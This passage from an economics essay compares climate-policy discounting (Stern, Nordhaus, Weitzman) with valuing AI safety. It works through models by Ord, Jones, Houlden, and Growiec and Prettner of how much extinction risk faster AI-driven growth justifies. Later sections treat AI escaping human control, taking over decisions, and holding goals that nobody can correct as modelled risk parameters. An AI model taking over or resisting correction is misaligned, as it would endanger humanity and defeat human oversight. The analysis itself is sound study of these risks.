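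A rich country's behaviour can make it harder for that country to defend a high η. Resources for the Future notes that economists have inferred η from the share of GDP that countries give in foreign aid. The less a country gives, the lower the η its aid implies. Suppose a country's aid budget implies an η of 0.5. With growth of 2% and Stern's ρ, its discount rate would be only 1.1%, and a dollar of damage in a century would count as 33 cents, more than Stern allowed. A small aid budget may only show that voters care little about foreigners, but even then the country can't cite aversion to inequality as its reason for doing little about the climate.

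The demand also applies to people who want large sacrifices for the future. A low η gives more weight to rich descendants' losses, but it also weakens poor people's claims on the rich today. An egalitarian who wants both strong climate policy and large transfers to the poor therefore needs another reason for the climate policy. She might argue that emissions harm people, and that the duty not to harm someone doesn't weaken as the victim gets richer.

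### Would Stern's values make people save nearly everything?

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, agreed with Stern that later people's welfare should count about equally, but he rejected η = 1. He thought it absurd to care so much about people in other centuries and so little about how consumption is distributed. He tested the two assumptions together by asking how much they would require a nation to save.

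Imagine an economy in which every investment earns 4% a year, however much people invest, and in which saving is the only source of growth. The Ramsey formula, rearranged, gives the growth rate of consumption that maximises welfare:

g = (r − ρ)/η = (4 − 0.1)/1 = 3.9%

The economy produces $4 a year for every $100 of capital. For capital to grow by 3.9% a year, people have to reinvest $3.90 of that $4. That means saving 97.5% of their income and living on the other 2.5%, for the sake of descendants who will be far richer. Britain at the time saved about 15%. Dasgupta concluded that following these values would impoverish the present generation, and that no one should accept them.

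Raising η lowers the recommended saving rate, but the rate remains high. The same economy should save 49% of its income with η = 2 and a third with η = 3.

Stern replied that the example leaves out technical progress. If new knowledge will make descendants richer whatever people do, there is less reason to save for them. Returns on capital also fall as people accumulate more of it, which the example rules out. The standard model of economic growth includes both effects, and the saving rate it recommends is easy to work out. Let α be the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, d the yearly rate at which capital wears out, Y output and K capital, with a constant population. Capital earns its net return plus enough to cover wear, so αY = (r + d)K. To keep capital growing as fast as consumption, people have to invest (g + d)K. Dividing that investment by output gives:

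saving rate = α(g + d)/(r + d)

With α at 0.3, d at 10%, and Stern's growth rate of 1.3% and discount rate of 1.4%, the optimal saving rate is just under 30%. In DICE, a more detailed model, the optimal saving rate never exceeds 32% with Stern's values, and the figure is 25% with the higher η he later adopted.

The 97.5% saving rate is mostly a product of Dasgupta's example, so Stern wins that part of the exchange. Still, the 30% that Stern's values give in the other formula is twice what the British were saving. Saving rates are also not a very sharp test, since Nordhaus's values give about 23% in the same formula, only seven points lower, while the two sets of values differ fifty-fold on what a dollar a century away is worth. The objection might return in an economy where machines do all the work. Output could then grow in proportion to capital, without returns falling, and Dasgupta's example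 would be a fair description.

Dasgupta's other complaint, that Stern hadn't reported how the results changed when η varied, has held up better. A higher η might justify spending more or less than 1% of GDP on the climate, depending on whether the risk of terrible damage outweighs the expected growth in consumption. Dasgupta also recalled that William Cline had used similar ethical values in 1992 and found that the benefits of aggressive emission cuts were about 1.3 times the costs, once he gave extra weight to the high-damage cases. Cline thought the cuts worthwhile even though he expected the future to be much richer.

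### When growth discounting gives the wrong answer

The discount rate applies to an average dollar lost by an average person in a future that grows as expected. Climate economists have pointed out that some climate damage fits that description badly. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), by Stern's own team, made a related argument: the team's case rested primarily on a detailed study of physical effects around the world, such as changes in the water cycle, rising seas and extreme weather, rather than on an aggregate model that runs for centuries. Deciding whether avoiding those effects is worth 1% of GDP still requires weights, but studying the effects directly makes it easier to see who gets hurt.

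Many of the victims may be poor. Suppose that a farmer a century from now still consumes only $10,000 a year because her region's economy has not grown. At η = 2, a dollar she loses matters sixteen times as much as one the American gives up today. After a hundred years of discounting at Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, it still matters 3.6 times as much. At the standard rate, which assumes that she has shared in average growth, it would be worth half a cent. Because she is poorer than the American, a higher η strengthens the case for paying. Schelling's question still applies, though, because helping her region grow might protect her better than cutting emissions would.

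The second problem is that economies grow unevenly. Factories can make more cars and phones but not more coral reefs. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, argue that as ordinary goods become plentiful and environmental goods scarcer, the relative price of environmental goods will rise. They added this effect to DICE and found that it can change the recommended emission cuts as much as a low discount rate does.

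To see why, take Nordhaus's figures again, and suppose that consumption of ordinary goods grows by 2% a year while the amount of unspoilt coast stays fixed. Suppose also that manufactured goods are a poor substitute for coast, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that the relative price of coast rises by 2% when ordinary goods become 1% more plentiful relative to it. The price of coast then rises by about 4% a year. A stretch worth $1 today will be worth about $50 in a century, and discounting that $50 at 5.5% gives 24 cents. Stern's rate gives almost the same value for an ordinary dollar, so the coast gets about that weight without any change to Nordhaus's ρ or η. If the coast also shrinks by 1% a year, its price rises by 6% a year, and losing a given stretch in a century counts for more than losing it today.

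The result depends on how replaceable the good is. With an elasticity of 2 instead of 0.5, the price of coast would rise by only 1% a year, and the future loss would count for little over a cent. People who have never seen a reef may not miss it much, or they may pay a great deal to visit the last one. Nobody can measure their tastes in advance. Still, the example shows that "people will be richer" is too crude a premise. Future people will have more of some goods, which lowers the value of giving them still more of those goods, but not the value of everything they might lose.

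Finally, growth itself is uncertain. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate, but he argued that economists are much less sure which rate to use than their models suggest. Over a century, that uncertainty matters enormously. Suppose growth will average either zero or 2.6% a year, with equal chances, instead of a certain 1.3%. With Stern's ρ, a dollar of damage in a century is then worth:

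| | Certain growth of 1.3% | Growth of 0% or 2.6%, equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 25 cents | 49 cents |
| η = 2 | 7 cents | 46 cents |

The choice between η = 1 and η = 2 changes the answer by a factor of 3.6 if growth is certain, but it hardly matters if growth is uncertain, because nearly all the expected value then comes from the future in which people are no richer than today.

The table assumes the same damage in both futures, which favors the case for spending. Fast growth would probably bring more emissions and put more property in the path of storms, so the damage might be greatest when the victims are richest. It could also be greatest in the poor future, if climate change is what stops the growth. Which is more likely is a question about climate and economics that choosing a value of η can't answer, and catastrophic outcomes make it even harder.

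### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

After decades of debate, there is still no definitive answer to how much future people's well-being should count against our own, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Cato criticises researchers who present their choice of discount rate as a scientific finding. It also criticises the Trump administration for dismissing attempts to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton. Declining to estimate the damage is still an ethical choice, because a regulator who leaves it out in effect values it at zero, which is lower than any figure Nordhaus proposed.

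Among people who still calculate discount rates, opinion has moved to somewhere between Stern's position and Nordhaus's. With growth of 2%, the median philosopher's values in the survey by Nesje and colleagues give a rate of nearly 2.6%. At that rate, a dollar of damage in a century is worth about 8 cents today. That is much the same as on Freeman and Groom's ordinary schedule, a third of Stern's figure and about seventeen times Nordhaus's. On these numbers, descendants' wealth is a good reason to require a higher return before spending money on them, but an investment that saves them $13 for each dollar spent would still be worth making.

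## Where does the comparison with climate policy fail?

Economists who apply growth discounting to climate change usually treat the damage as the loss of a share of a growing income. Weitzman (2011) works through an extreme case in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He takes the damage formula from Nordhaus's DICE model, which puts the loss from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output, and supposes that the warming arrives after two centuries of growth at 2% a year. People would then be 44 times richer than today, compared with 55 times richer without the warming, as if growth had been 1.9% a year all along.

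Weitzman didn't believe this about 10°C of warming, and he added that Nordhaus never meant the formula to cover such temperatures. But if a harm does take this form, descendants' wealth is an excellent reason not to pay much to prevent it. If today's average consumption is $40,000, each of those people loses $440,000 a year. With η = 2, that loss hurts each of them no more than losing about $180 would hurt an American who consumes $40,000 a year.

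Some harms from AI would look like this too. Extinction wouldn't, and there are other reasons why the climate reasoning carries over badly.

### Losing a life and losing a dollar

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that growth discounting doesn't apply to extinction, so ηg should be zero when survival is at stake. The term is there because an extra dollar does less for people who already have plenty. Extinction would take away their lives, and the richer they are, the more they would lose. Ord also rejects pure time preference, so the only remaining reason to discount is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause.

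The earlier example with η = 2 and ū = 7 supports him. For someone ten times richer than today's average American, a dollar counts a hundredth as much, but a year of life (6.9 units of welfare against 6) counts 15% more. The table shows how bad several losses are for the richer person, each as a multiple of how bad it is for the American.

| Loss | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 0.1 | 0.01 |
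| A fifth of a year's consumption | 1 | 0.1 |
| A fall to $20,000 a year | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| A year of life | 1.38 | 1.15 |

Growth discounting applies only to the top row. In the lower rows, greater wealth is no longer a reason to give a person's loss less weight, whatever the value of η. Being reduced to $20,000 is worse for a richer person because she loses more.

Regulators routinely discount the benefits of rules that will save lives decades from now, which may seem to conflict with Ord's argument. Sunstein and Rowell answer that nobody wants to discount life or health as such, only the money that might be used to protect them. In the example, the richer person values a year of her life at 69 times her consumption of $400,000, or $27.6 million. A dollar counts for a hundredth as much in her hands as in the American's, so this becomes $276,000, or 15% more than the $240,000 at which he values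 a year of his life. Analysts can therefore apply growth discounting in full without undervaluing future lives, provided they first let the price of life rise with wealth. Pricing the future year at today's $240,000 and then discounting it wrongly gives $2,400.

Ord's reasoning also applies to deaths from climate change. A person who dies in a flood loses everything, which is different from a thousand people each losing a thousandth of what they have. Without the deaths, the harm to people who are still poor and the loss of coasts that manufactured goods can't replace, climate change would be surprisingly mild, only somewhat reducing the supply of ordinary goods. One remedy is for governments to report lost consumption, lost nature, harm to the poor, deaths and the risk of global catastrophe separately, instead of combining them into a single discounted sum.

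Part of the contrast between AI and climate change comes from describing climate change poorly. But extinction makes up much more of the case for AI safety than of the case for climate policy. Economic growth also protects people from the climate in a way that it may not protect them from AI. Richer people can afford sea walls, air conditioning and better medicine, so a given amount of warming should kill fewer of them. That is a fair reason to expect fewer deaths, though not to care less about each one. It is hard to see what rich people could buy to protect themselves from an AI system that had escaped human control.

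Climate calculations do include extinction, but as a fixed background risk. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the Stern Review's allowance of 0.1% a year implies barely a 90% chance that humanity survives a century. If a safety programme raised that chance to 95%, an analyst who kept the 0.1% fixed in her discount rate would record no benefit.

Pure time preference, which caused so much trouble between Stern and Nordhaus, drops out of at least one comparison about AI. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), supposes that a society must either build a risky technology or do without it for good. Let V be the total weighted welfare of the future without the technology. If people survive its arrival, it multiplies everyone's welfare at every later date by k. If they don't, there is no welfare at all. With a probability s of surviving, the expected value of going ahead is s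 × k × V, so the two options are equally good when

s × k × V = V, or s = 1/k

The discount rate affects the size of V, but V cancels, as do the size of later populations and any extinction hazard that remains afterwards. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer overnight, and consumption would otherwise stay constant. With η = 2, k is 1.15, and the break-even chance of survival is 87%. Someone with a ρ of zero and someone with a ρ of 3% should therefore both refuse any risk above 13%.

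The value of η still matters because it determines k. The choice between risky AI now and no AI ever is also odd. Ord notes that the people leading the concern about AI mostly want developers to go more slowly and carefully, not to give it up. He admits that the discount rate does affect how many years of delay a given cut in risk is worth.

### The riches and the risk come from the same place

In climate models, most economic growth usually comes from technology and investment that would exist with or without global warming, and warming then subtracts from it. With AI, the future wealth and the danger come from the same systems. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the futures where it could raise living standards most. It is therefore a mistake to assume that our descendants will be rich when estimating what safety is worth to them, because their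 wealth may depend on whether anyone paid for safety.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes people ten times richer, and a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves the survivors with half of today's consumption. With η = 2, a dollar that reaches future people either way has an expected weight of:

0.9 × 1/100 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.009 + 0.4 ≈ 0.41

If the tenfold income were certain, the weight would be 0.01. A one-in-ten chance of disaster makes the dollar 41 times as valuable, and 98% of its value comes from the disaster. (With η = 1, the weight rises less dramatically, from 0.10 to 0.29.)

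The benefit a safety measure has to bring therefore depends heavily on the future in which it helps people. A measure that helps only if AI goes well has to bring them about $111 for each dollar spent today. One that helps only after the disaster, such as a food reserve or a power grid that can run without AI, has to bring them $2.50.

Preventing the disaster altogether would be better still, but growth discounting can badly undervalue it. Prevention raises the average person's consumption from half of today's level to ten times today's level, a gain of $380,000 a year. An analyst who reasons that the beneficiaries will be ten times richer would count each of those dollars as one cent, for a total of $3,800. But the first dollars lift people out of poverty and are worth up to $4 each. The gain in welfare is 6.9 − 5 = 1.9 units, worth $76,000 at the value of a dollar to today's average American.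 The analyst has undervalued prevention by a factor of 20. The 10% probability doesn't change that factor, because it multiplies both figures.

This argument doesn't work in the same way for extinction. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, nobody is there to receive the dollar in the bad future, and the dollar's expected weight falls back to 0.009. Saving money for descendants then looks slightly worse than if they were sure to be rich. But preventing the disaster becomes more valuable. It is worth 0.69 units a year (10% of 6.9) for each person who would live as a result, compared with 0.19 for preventing the disaster that leaves survivors.

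The link between wealth and risk can also weaken the case for paying. Safety spending may achieve a lot if AI turns out to be powerful, but in that case people in a century will be very rich. If AI turns out to be weak, they will be only moderately rich, and the spending will achieve little. So if the harm would only take away a small part of their wealth, the spending helps mainly in the futures where an extra dollar matters least. Climate policy has a similar ambiguity, since fast growth tends to produce more emissions.

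Anyone who objects to safety spending on the grounds that AI will make our descendants very rich is assuming that AI will be developed and will go well. Using that assumption to show that safety isn't needed would be circular.

### When the harm comes, and who has to wait

Even drastic emission cuts would have little effect on the climate within fifty years, and Weitzman's worst cases are a couple of centuries away. Most of the people who pay for those cuts will die before the main benefits arrive. If dangerous AI arrives within a few decades, it will threaten many of the people who paid for safety, so they have a self-interested reason to pay.

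For people alive today, growth discounting only concerns how a person values her own later money. Someone whose consumption grows by 2% a year will be about 22% richer in ten years. With η = 2, a dollar then is worth as much to her as 67 cents now, but a year of life then contains 3% more welfare than a year now. Sunstein and Rowell suggest that regulators use what people are willing to pay today to reduce a later risk. That is also easy to apply to her, because regulators can ask her, but they can't ask people who haven't been born.

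Estimates of how much of the risk falls on living people depend on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is a century away, most of the people who benefit from safety spending today will not be the people who paid for it, much as with climate policy.

Schelling could describe emission cuts as foreign aid, with rich countries paying and poor countries benefiting. Safety measures that delay AI might do the reverse, because some of the people who have to wait for cheaper medicine and higher wages are poor and need them more than most Americans do.

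Jones's model implies that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them relative to a year of life. With η = 2, a person who consumes $80,000 a year values a year of life at 13 times her yearly consumption. The multiple falls to 6 at $40,000 and 2.5 at $20,000.

The direction is plausible, but the formula fails for the world's poor, who matter most here. For the poor worker on $10,000, it gives 0.75, which means that she values a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones notes that a figure below 1 makes no sense, because she has to be alive to consume anything. With η = 1, the worker's figure is 4.6, not very far below the American's 6. So we can't use the model to determine how much more risk the world's poor would accept, which also depends on whether AI's benefits would reach them.

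Delaying AI may also cause deaths. In Jones's model, a person cares only about her total risk of dying, so a 1% chance of dying from disease is as bad for her as a 1% chance of dying because AI kills everyone. If AI would cure diseases, the calculation should count the people who die waiting for it as well as those whom safety saves, and growth discounting doesn't reduce the weight of either group's lives. Emission cuts can also cause deaths, for instance if they prevent poor households from getting electricity, but most of their cost is money.

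None of this is an argument against funding safety research by taxing rich people or AI companies. That takes little from the poor unless it also slows AI down.

### Nobody left to compensate

A dollar invested at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5% a year grows to $211 in a century. Descendants could use that money to build sea walls, move farms or compensate the people who lose their homes.

If humanity goes extinct, the fund has no owner and does nothing for the people who died, however large it has grown. A 10% chance that humanity dies out first lowers the expected amount that reaches anyone from $211 to $190. The fund would also be useless after a catastrophe that left people alive but with nothing worth living for, which Ord models as welfare falling to zero. Richer descendants can spend some of their wealth on protection only if protection is still available.

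Investment returns still affect when to spend. At a 5.5% annual return, a safety budget invested for twenty years would nearly triple. Someone who expects the danger much later than that might do better to invest now and pay for research when it is better informed. Waiting is a bad idea if the danger may come sooner, or if early research shapes how people build AI systems.

Climate change also gives people more time to notice their mistakes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) suggests that climate catastrophes unfold more slowly than some others, which leaves more chance to learn and change course. But it also points to long lags in the climate system. Greenhouse gases released today will affect temperatures for centuries, so people may understand the problem well before they can stop it. An AI disaster might be over in weeks. But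 smaller failures may come first, and developers could learn from those much faster than anyone learns from the climate. Whether AI leaves less room for correction than the climate therefore depends on whether smaller failures come before the disaster and resemble it.

### Where the comparison holds

The climate reasoning still works for an AI harm that only makes a rich future somewhat less rich. For example, a few companies might use AI to capture whole industries and charge high prices that leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. These are the numbers in Weitzman's example, so the loss is again equivalent to about $180 a year for today's average American if η is 2, or $8,000 if η is 1. People who used η = 2 to argue against expensive emission cuts should be equally reluctant to pay to prevent this loss, unless it falls on people who haven't shared in the growth.

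Governments also have similar reasons to leave both problems to each other. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people spends $1 billion on a measure that brings the world $10 billion of benefits, spread evenly. Its own citizens get $400 million, so a government that cares only about them won't pay, even though the world would gain ten times the cost. This is true of both emission cuts and AI safety research that everyone can use. But if the measure brings the world $50 billion, the country's share is $2 billion, and paying is in its interest regardless of what other countries do. Preventing extinction may well be that valuable. However, a government that slows AI development may fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead, a drawback that cutting emissions mostly lacks.

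Weitzman's work on catastrophic risk shows the most important similarity between climate policy and AI safety. He argued that standard climate economics fails for extreme warming, for reasons that are mostly not specific to climate.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. With η = 2, a dollar is worth 4 times as much to people at half of today's consumption, 16 times as much at a quarter and 64 times as much at an eighth. After weighting by probability, these outcomes add 4 cents, 8 cents, 16 cents and so on to the expected value of a sure future dollar. Each outcome adds more than the one before, so the total is infinite. If each outcome were only an eighth as likely as the one before, they would add 4 cents, 2 cents, 1 cent and so on, for a total of 8 cents.

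The expected value of a sure future dollar therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse. A distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme. In what Weitzman called the dismal theorem, the probabilities eventually fall more slowly than in either example, and the expected value is infinite for any η above zero. He thought that such tails arise naturally when people know little about a danger. Extreme events happen too rarely for past experience to establish how likely they are, so anyone who admits that ignorance has to assign some probability to very bad outcomes.

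Data about ordinary outcomes don't settle the matter. In his 2011 paper, Weitzman compared two probability curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4% and the thin-tailed one less than one in a million. (Climate scientists have narrowed the range of likely warming since then, and Weitzman called his own estimates of extreme warming crude.)

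No one should give up everything to avoid an infinitely bad expectation, and Weitzman didn't propose that. He removed the infinity by limiting how bad things can get, using a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life. But the answer then depends on that parameter. In one of his examples, η is 2, the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.5%, and the parameter is 1,000. Before any discounting, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, the figure is 33% if the parameter is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. Weitzman concluded that the debate about discounting may matter less than the debate about how bad a climate disaster could be.

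Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only when the risks have fat tails and people are strongly risk-averse. He was right that it isn't a general law. But lowering risk aversion from η = 2 to η = 1 isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, since the proof needs only some aversion to risk as consumption approaches zero. Knowing that the possible damage has a limit is a better way to avoid it.

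Weitzman thought people knew enough about some dangers to judge how likely they were. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. With genetically modified crops, he argued, countless combinations of genes have already been through natural selection, so an engineered plant is unlikely to overrun the wild ones. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen disasters that might, at their worst, compare with climate change. His intuition in 2009 was that none of the others was nearly as critical as climate change, but he didn't explain why he ranked computers lower. By his own tests, they belong beside climate change, because there is no record of how often machines more capable than people get out of control, and such machines haven't been through natural selection.

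The risk of catastrophe doesn't justify every safety measure regardless of cost. Weitzman asked how the tail of climate risk compares with the tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. AI raises the same difficulty. A long halt might let a less careful government take the lead, or leave people without a tool that could have stopped the next pandemic. If halting and continuing both have tails fat enough to make the expected loss infinite, comparing expected losses can't show which is better. Someone still has to estimate how much each measure reduces the chance of disaster and what it costs.

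## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

If the safest course is to use advanced AI sparingly or not at all, the main cost of safety is the growth people give up. Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* how much extinction risk that growth would justify. In his first model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g, but each year of use carries a probability h of killing everyone. Society chooses only T, the number of years to run it.

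To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), and the survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) a year forever, where c₀ is consumption today. With N people and pure time preference ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−hT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

### When to switch the AI off

Running the AI a little longer makes the survivors richer and makes survival less likely. The best stopping point is where the two effects balance:

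h · u(c) = g · c · u′(c)

On the left is the chance of extinction in one more year of use, times the welfare that each person would lose. On the right is the welfare each person gets when her consumption rises by a fraction g. Dividing both sides by h · c · u′(c) gives the rule

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g/h

Here v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, c. A year of life provides u(c) units of welfare. Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), converts this welfare into dollars, and dividing by c converts those dollars into years of consumption. For the average American today, v is about 6, the figure Jones takes from the value of a statistical life.

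Suppose that g is 10% and h is 1%. For today's American, v is 6, so another year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. It brings 10%, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, v rises, and when it reaches 10, the cost equals the 10% gain and they should switch the AI off. If h is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start, and they should never switch it on.

For the utility function used so far,

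v(c) = ū + log c if η = 1, and v(c) = ū · c^(η−1) − 1/(η−1) if η > 1

v rises with income because a richer person has a slightly better year to lose and gets less from each dollar she would give up to keep it. The second effect is much the stronger when η is high. At η = 1, consumption has to grow 2.7-fold to raise v by one. At η = 2, v is 7c − 1 (with today's average consumption set to 1), so it rises almost in proportion to consumption.

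N and ρ cancel out of the rule, as they do in Ord's comparison, because N/ρ multiplies both the loss from extinction and the gain from growth. Someone who cares only about people alive now would therefore run the AI for as long as someone who cares about all future generations. The model also contains no transfer from poor to rich, since the people who take the risk become as rich as their descendants. These results all depend on the growth arriving at once.

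### How long, and at what risk

The table shows the best choice when g is 10%, h is 1% and v starts at 6. Jones reports the rows for η = 1, 2 and 3. The other two rows use the same formula and cover the range where many estimates of η lie.

| η | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
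| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At η = 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At η = 2, it should stop after four and a half years. If h is 2% instead of 1%, every row of the table becomes zero years and zero risk. Jones calls the two hazards "completely made up", so the table is best read as showing how much the answer changes with η and h.

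At η = 1, a safer AI oddly makes extinction more likely, because people keep it running for so much longer. The formula implies that the total hazard, hT, is 1 − 6h/g. If h is halved to 0.5%, society should run the AI for 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction. As h approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. After 140 years, each person would consume about $48 billion a year, and the evidence on η doesn't show that the logarithm still describes the value of money at that level. At η = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever g and h are.

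Underestimating η also loses more welfare than overestimating it. If the true value is 2 but society acts as if it were 1 and runs the AI for 40 years, expected welfare falls from today's 6 to 4.7, whereas the right choice would have raised it to 6.1. If the true value is 1 but society acts as if it were 2, expected welfare is 6.2 instead of 6.7. Someone unsure between the two values should therefore lean towards caution.

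In Jones's first model, all growth comes from AI. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) instead assumes that ordinary growth of 2% a year continues whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years of use. With η just above 1, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

It's easy to see why when η is exactly 1. If g₀ is ordinary growth, the stopping rule becomes

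v(c) = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ

The AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and the last term reflects that extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve even without the AI. Society should stop when v reaches 7.3, after about 13 years, if ρ is 3%, but should never start if ρ is 1%. Pure time preference no longer cancels out, because people who care more about later generations have more ordinary growth to lose.

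The effect is larger at η = 2. The same reasoning rules out any use of the AI for every ρ below 7%, so the four and a half years of use in the table fall to zero. People who benefit little from extra wealth, and who will become moderately rich anyway, have almost nothing to gain by risking extinction.

### Unlimited riches and longer lives

In Jones's second model, growth arrives over time and society makes a single decision. It either adopts AI permanently, with a one-off chance that everyone dies immediately, or permanently does without it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. After allowing for births, welfare counts for 1% less with each year of delay.

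These are the highest one-off extinction risks that society should accept:

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited growth | Unlimited growth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At η = 2, even infinite wealth adds little, because it can only raise utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7. Average utility over the whole discounted future would be 6.5 with ordinary growth, 6.83 with AI and 10% growth, and 7 with infinite wealth. The rise from 6.5 to 7 justifies a risk of extinction only if that risk is below 0.5/7, or 7.1%.

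When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so unlimited growth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones reasonably finds this unappealing. The result is a better argument against using log utility (η = 1) for such extreme wealth than for accepting the risk.

The ceiling, ū, may rise as people invent things, though. Houlden credits this point to the economist Philip Trammell, who notes that someone with infinite wealth today can buy medicines, foods and electronics that no one could have bought a thousand years ago. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk for unlimited growth at η = 2 would rise from 7% to 19%. Ordinary growth also brings new products, so the 19% has to be reduced to account for those that would have been invented anyway.

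Longer lives justify far more extinction risk than greater wealth does. Jones describes the gain from lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Living longer adds years at roughly full value, while getting richer adds a little welfare to each year. With a 1% annual death rate and 1% discounting, each person alive today can expect 50 discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises that to 67, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody got any richer.

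So a high η is no longer a reason for great caution if AI would extend lives. But the 29% in the table is based on a comparison with a world in which medicine never improves. If ordinary research would halve the death rate anyway, the acceptable risk at η = 2 and 10% growth falls back to about 4%. The acceptable risk depends on how much extra life people can get only by taking the gamble, and someone who could get the same medicine from a safer AI a few years later would lose only the years in between by waiting.

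Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI also reduces deaths. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. At η = 2, this cuts the acceptable risk for unlimited growth from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever, and with so little discounting the extra people account for most of the total welfare.

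Jones shows that the result doesn't need endless population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time, and a utilitarian who adds up their welfare would accept up to a 50% risk. Houlden notes that someone who counts welfare this way would take a 50–50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, and keep taking it until almost certainly no one was left.

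### The two effects of η

A high η was a reason to pay less in the earlier sections, but in Jones's models it is a reason to take less risk, and so to give up more growth for safety.

The shape of the utility function affects the case for present sacrifice in two opposing ways. A high η lowers the weight of money given to richer descendants, which counts against sacrifice. It also lowers the value of the wealth people would be risking their survival to gain, which counts in favor of sacrifice. The next table shows both effects. Its last column applies Ord's break-even calculation to an AI that would immediately make everyone 55 times richer, when consumption would otherwise stay constant.

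| η | Weight on a dollar for someone 55 times richer | Highest acceptable risk of extinction for becoming 55 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 cents | 40% |
| 1.25 | 0.67 cents | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 cents | 22% |
| 2 | 0.03 cents | 14% |
| 3 | 0.0006 cents | 8% |

A critic of safety spending might say both that our descendants will be too rich to need our money and that the wealth from AI is worth a serious risk of extinction, but the first claim requires a high η and the second a low one. Stern's η of 1 gives a good deal of weight to the losses of rich descendants, but it would also have him accept the largest extinction risk in the table in exchange for faster growth.

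Which effect matters depends on what people give up for safety and what they get in return. If they give up growth to improve the chance of survival, only the second effect applies, and a high η makes the sacrifice small because the lost riches would have added little to anyone's welfare. If people today give up money to protect the consumption of rich people in the future, only the first effect applies. If people give up a little money to reduce their own risk of death, η hardly matters, because the v of 6 comes from what Americans already pay for safety and stays at 6 whichever η fits the rest of their behaviour.

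### Near-zero tolerance for risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much more cautious results in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, explosive growth is possible only if such AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. People therefore choose between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with no risk from AI and growth of perhaps 30% a year with a risk of extinction.

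They split that risk into four steps. Let p₁ be the chance that the AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ the chance that its goals start out right but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% chance, p(doom) is about 19%. Splitting the risk into steps separates an immediate disaster from a delayed one, which Jones doesn't do. The probabilities are guesses, and Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps. They ask how high a p(doom) society should tolerate rather than predicting it.

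In their baseline, η is 1.5 and ρ is 3%. A planner who wants to maximise welfare should then accept:

- an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%
- a risk of at most 1.2% that uncorrectable AI kills everyone after 50 years, on top of an immediate risk of 0.003%
- certain extinction, if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover
- no AI takeover at all, if the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption

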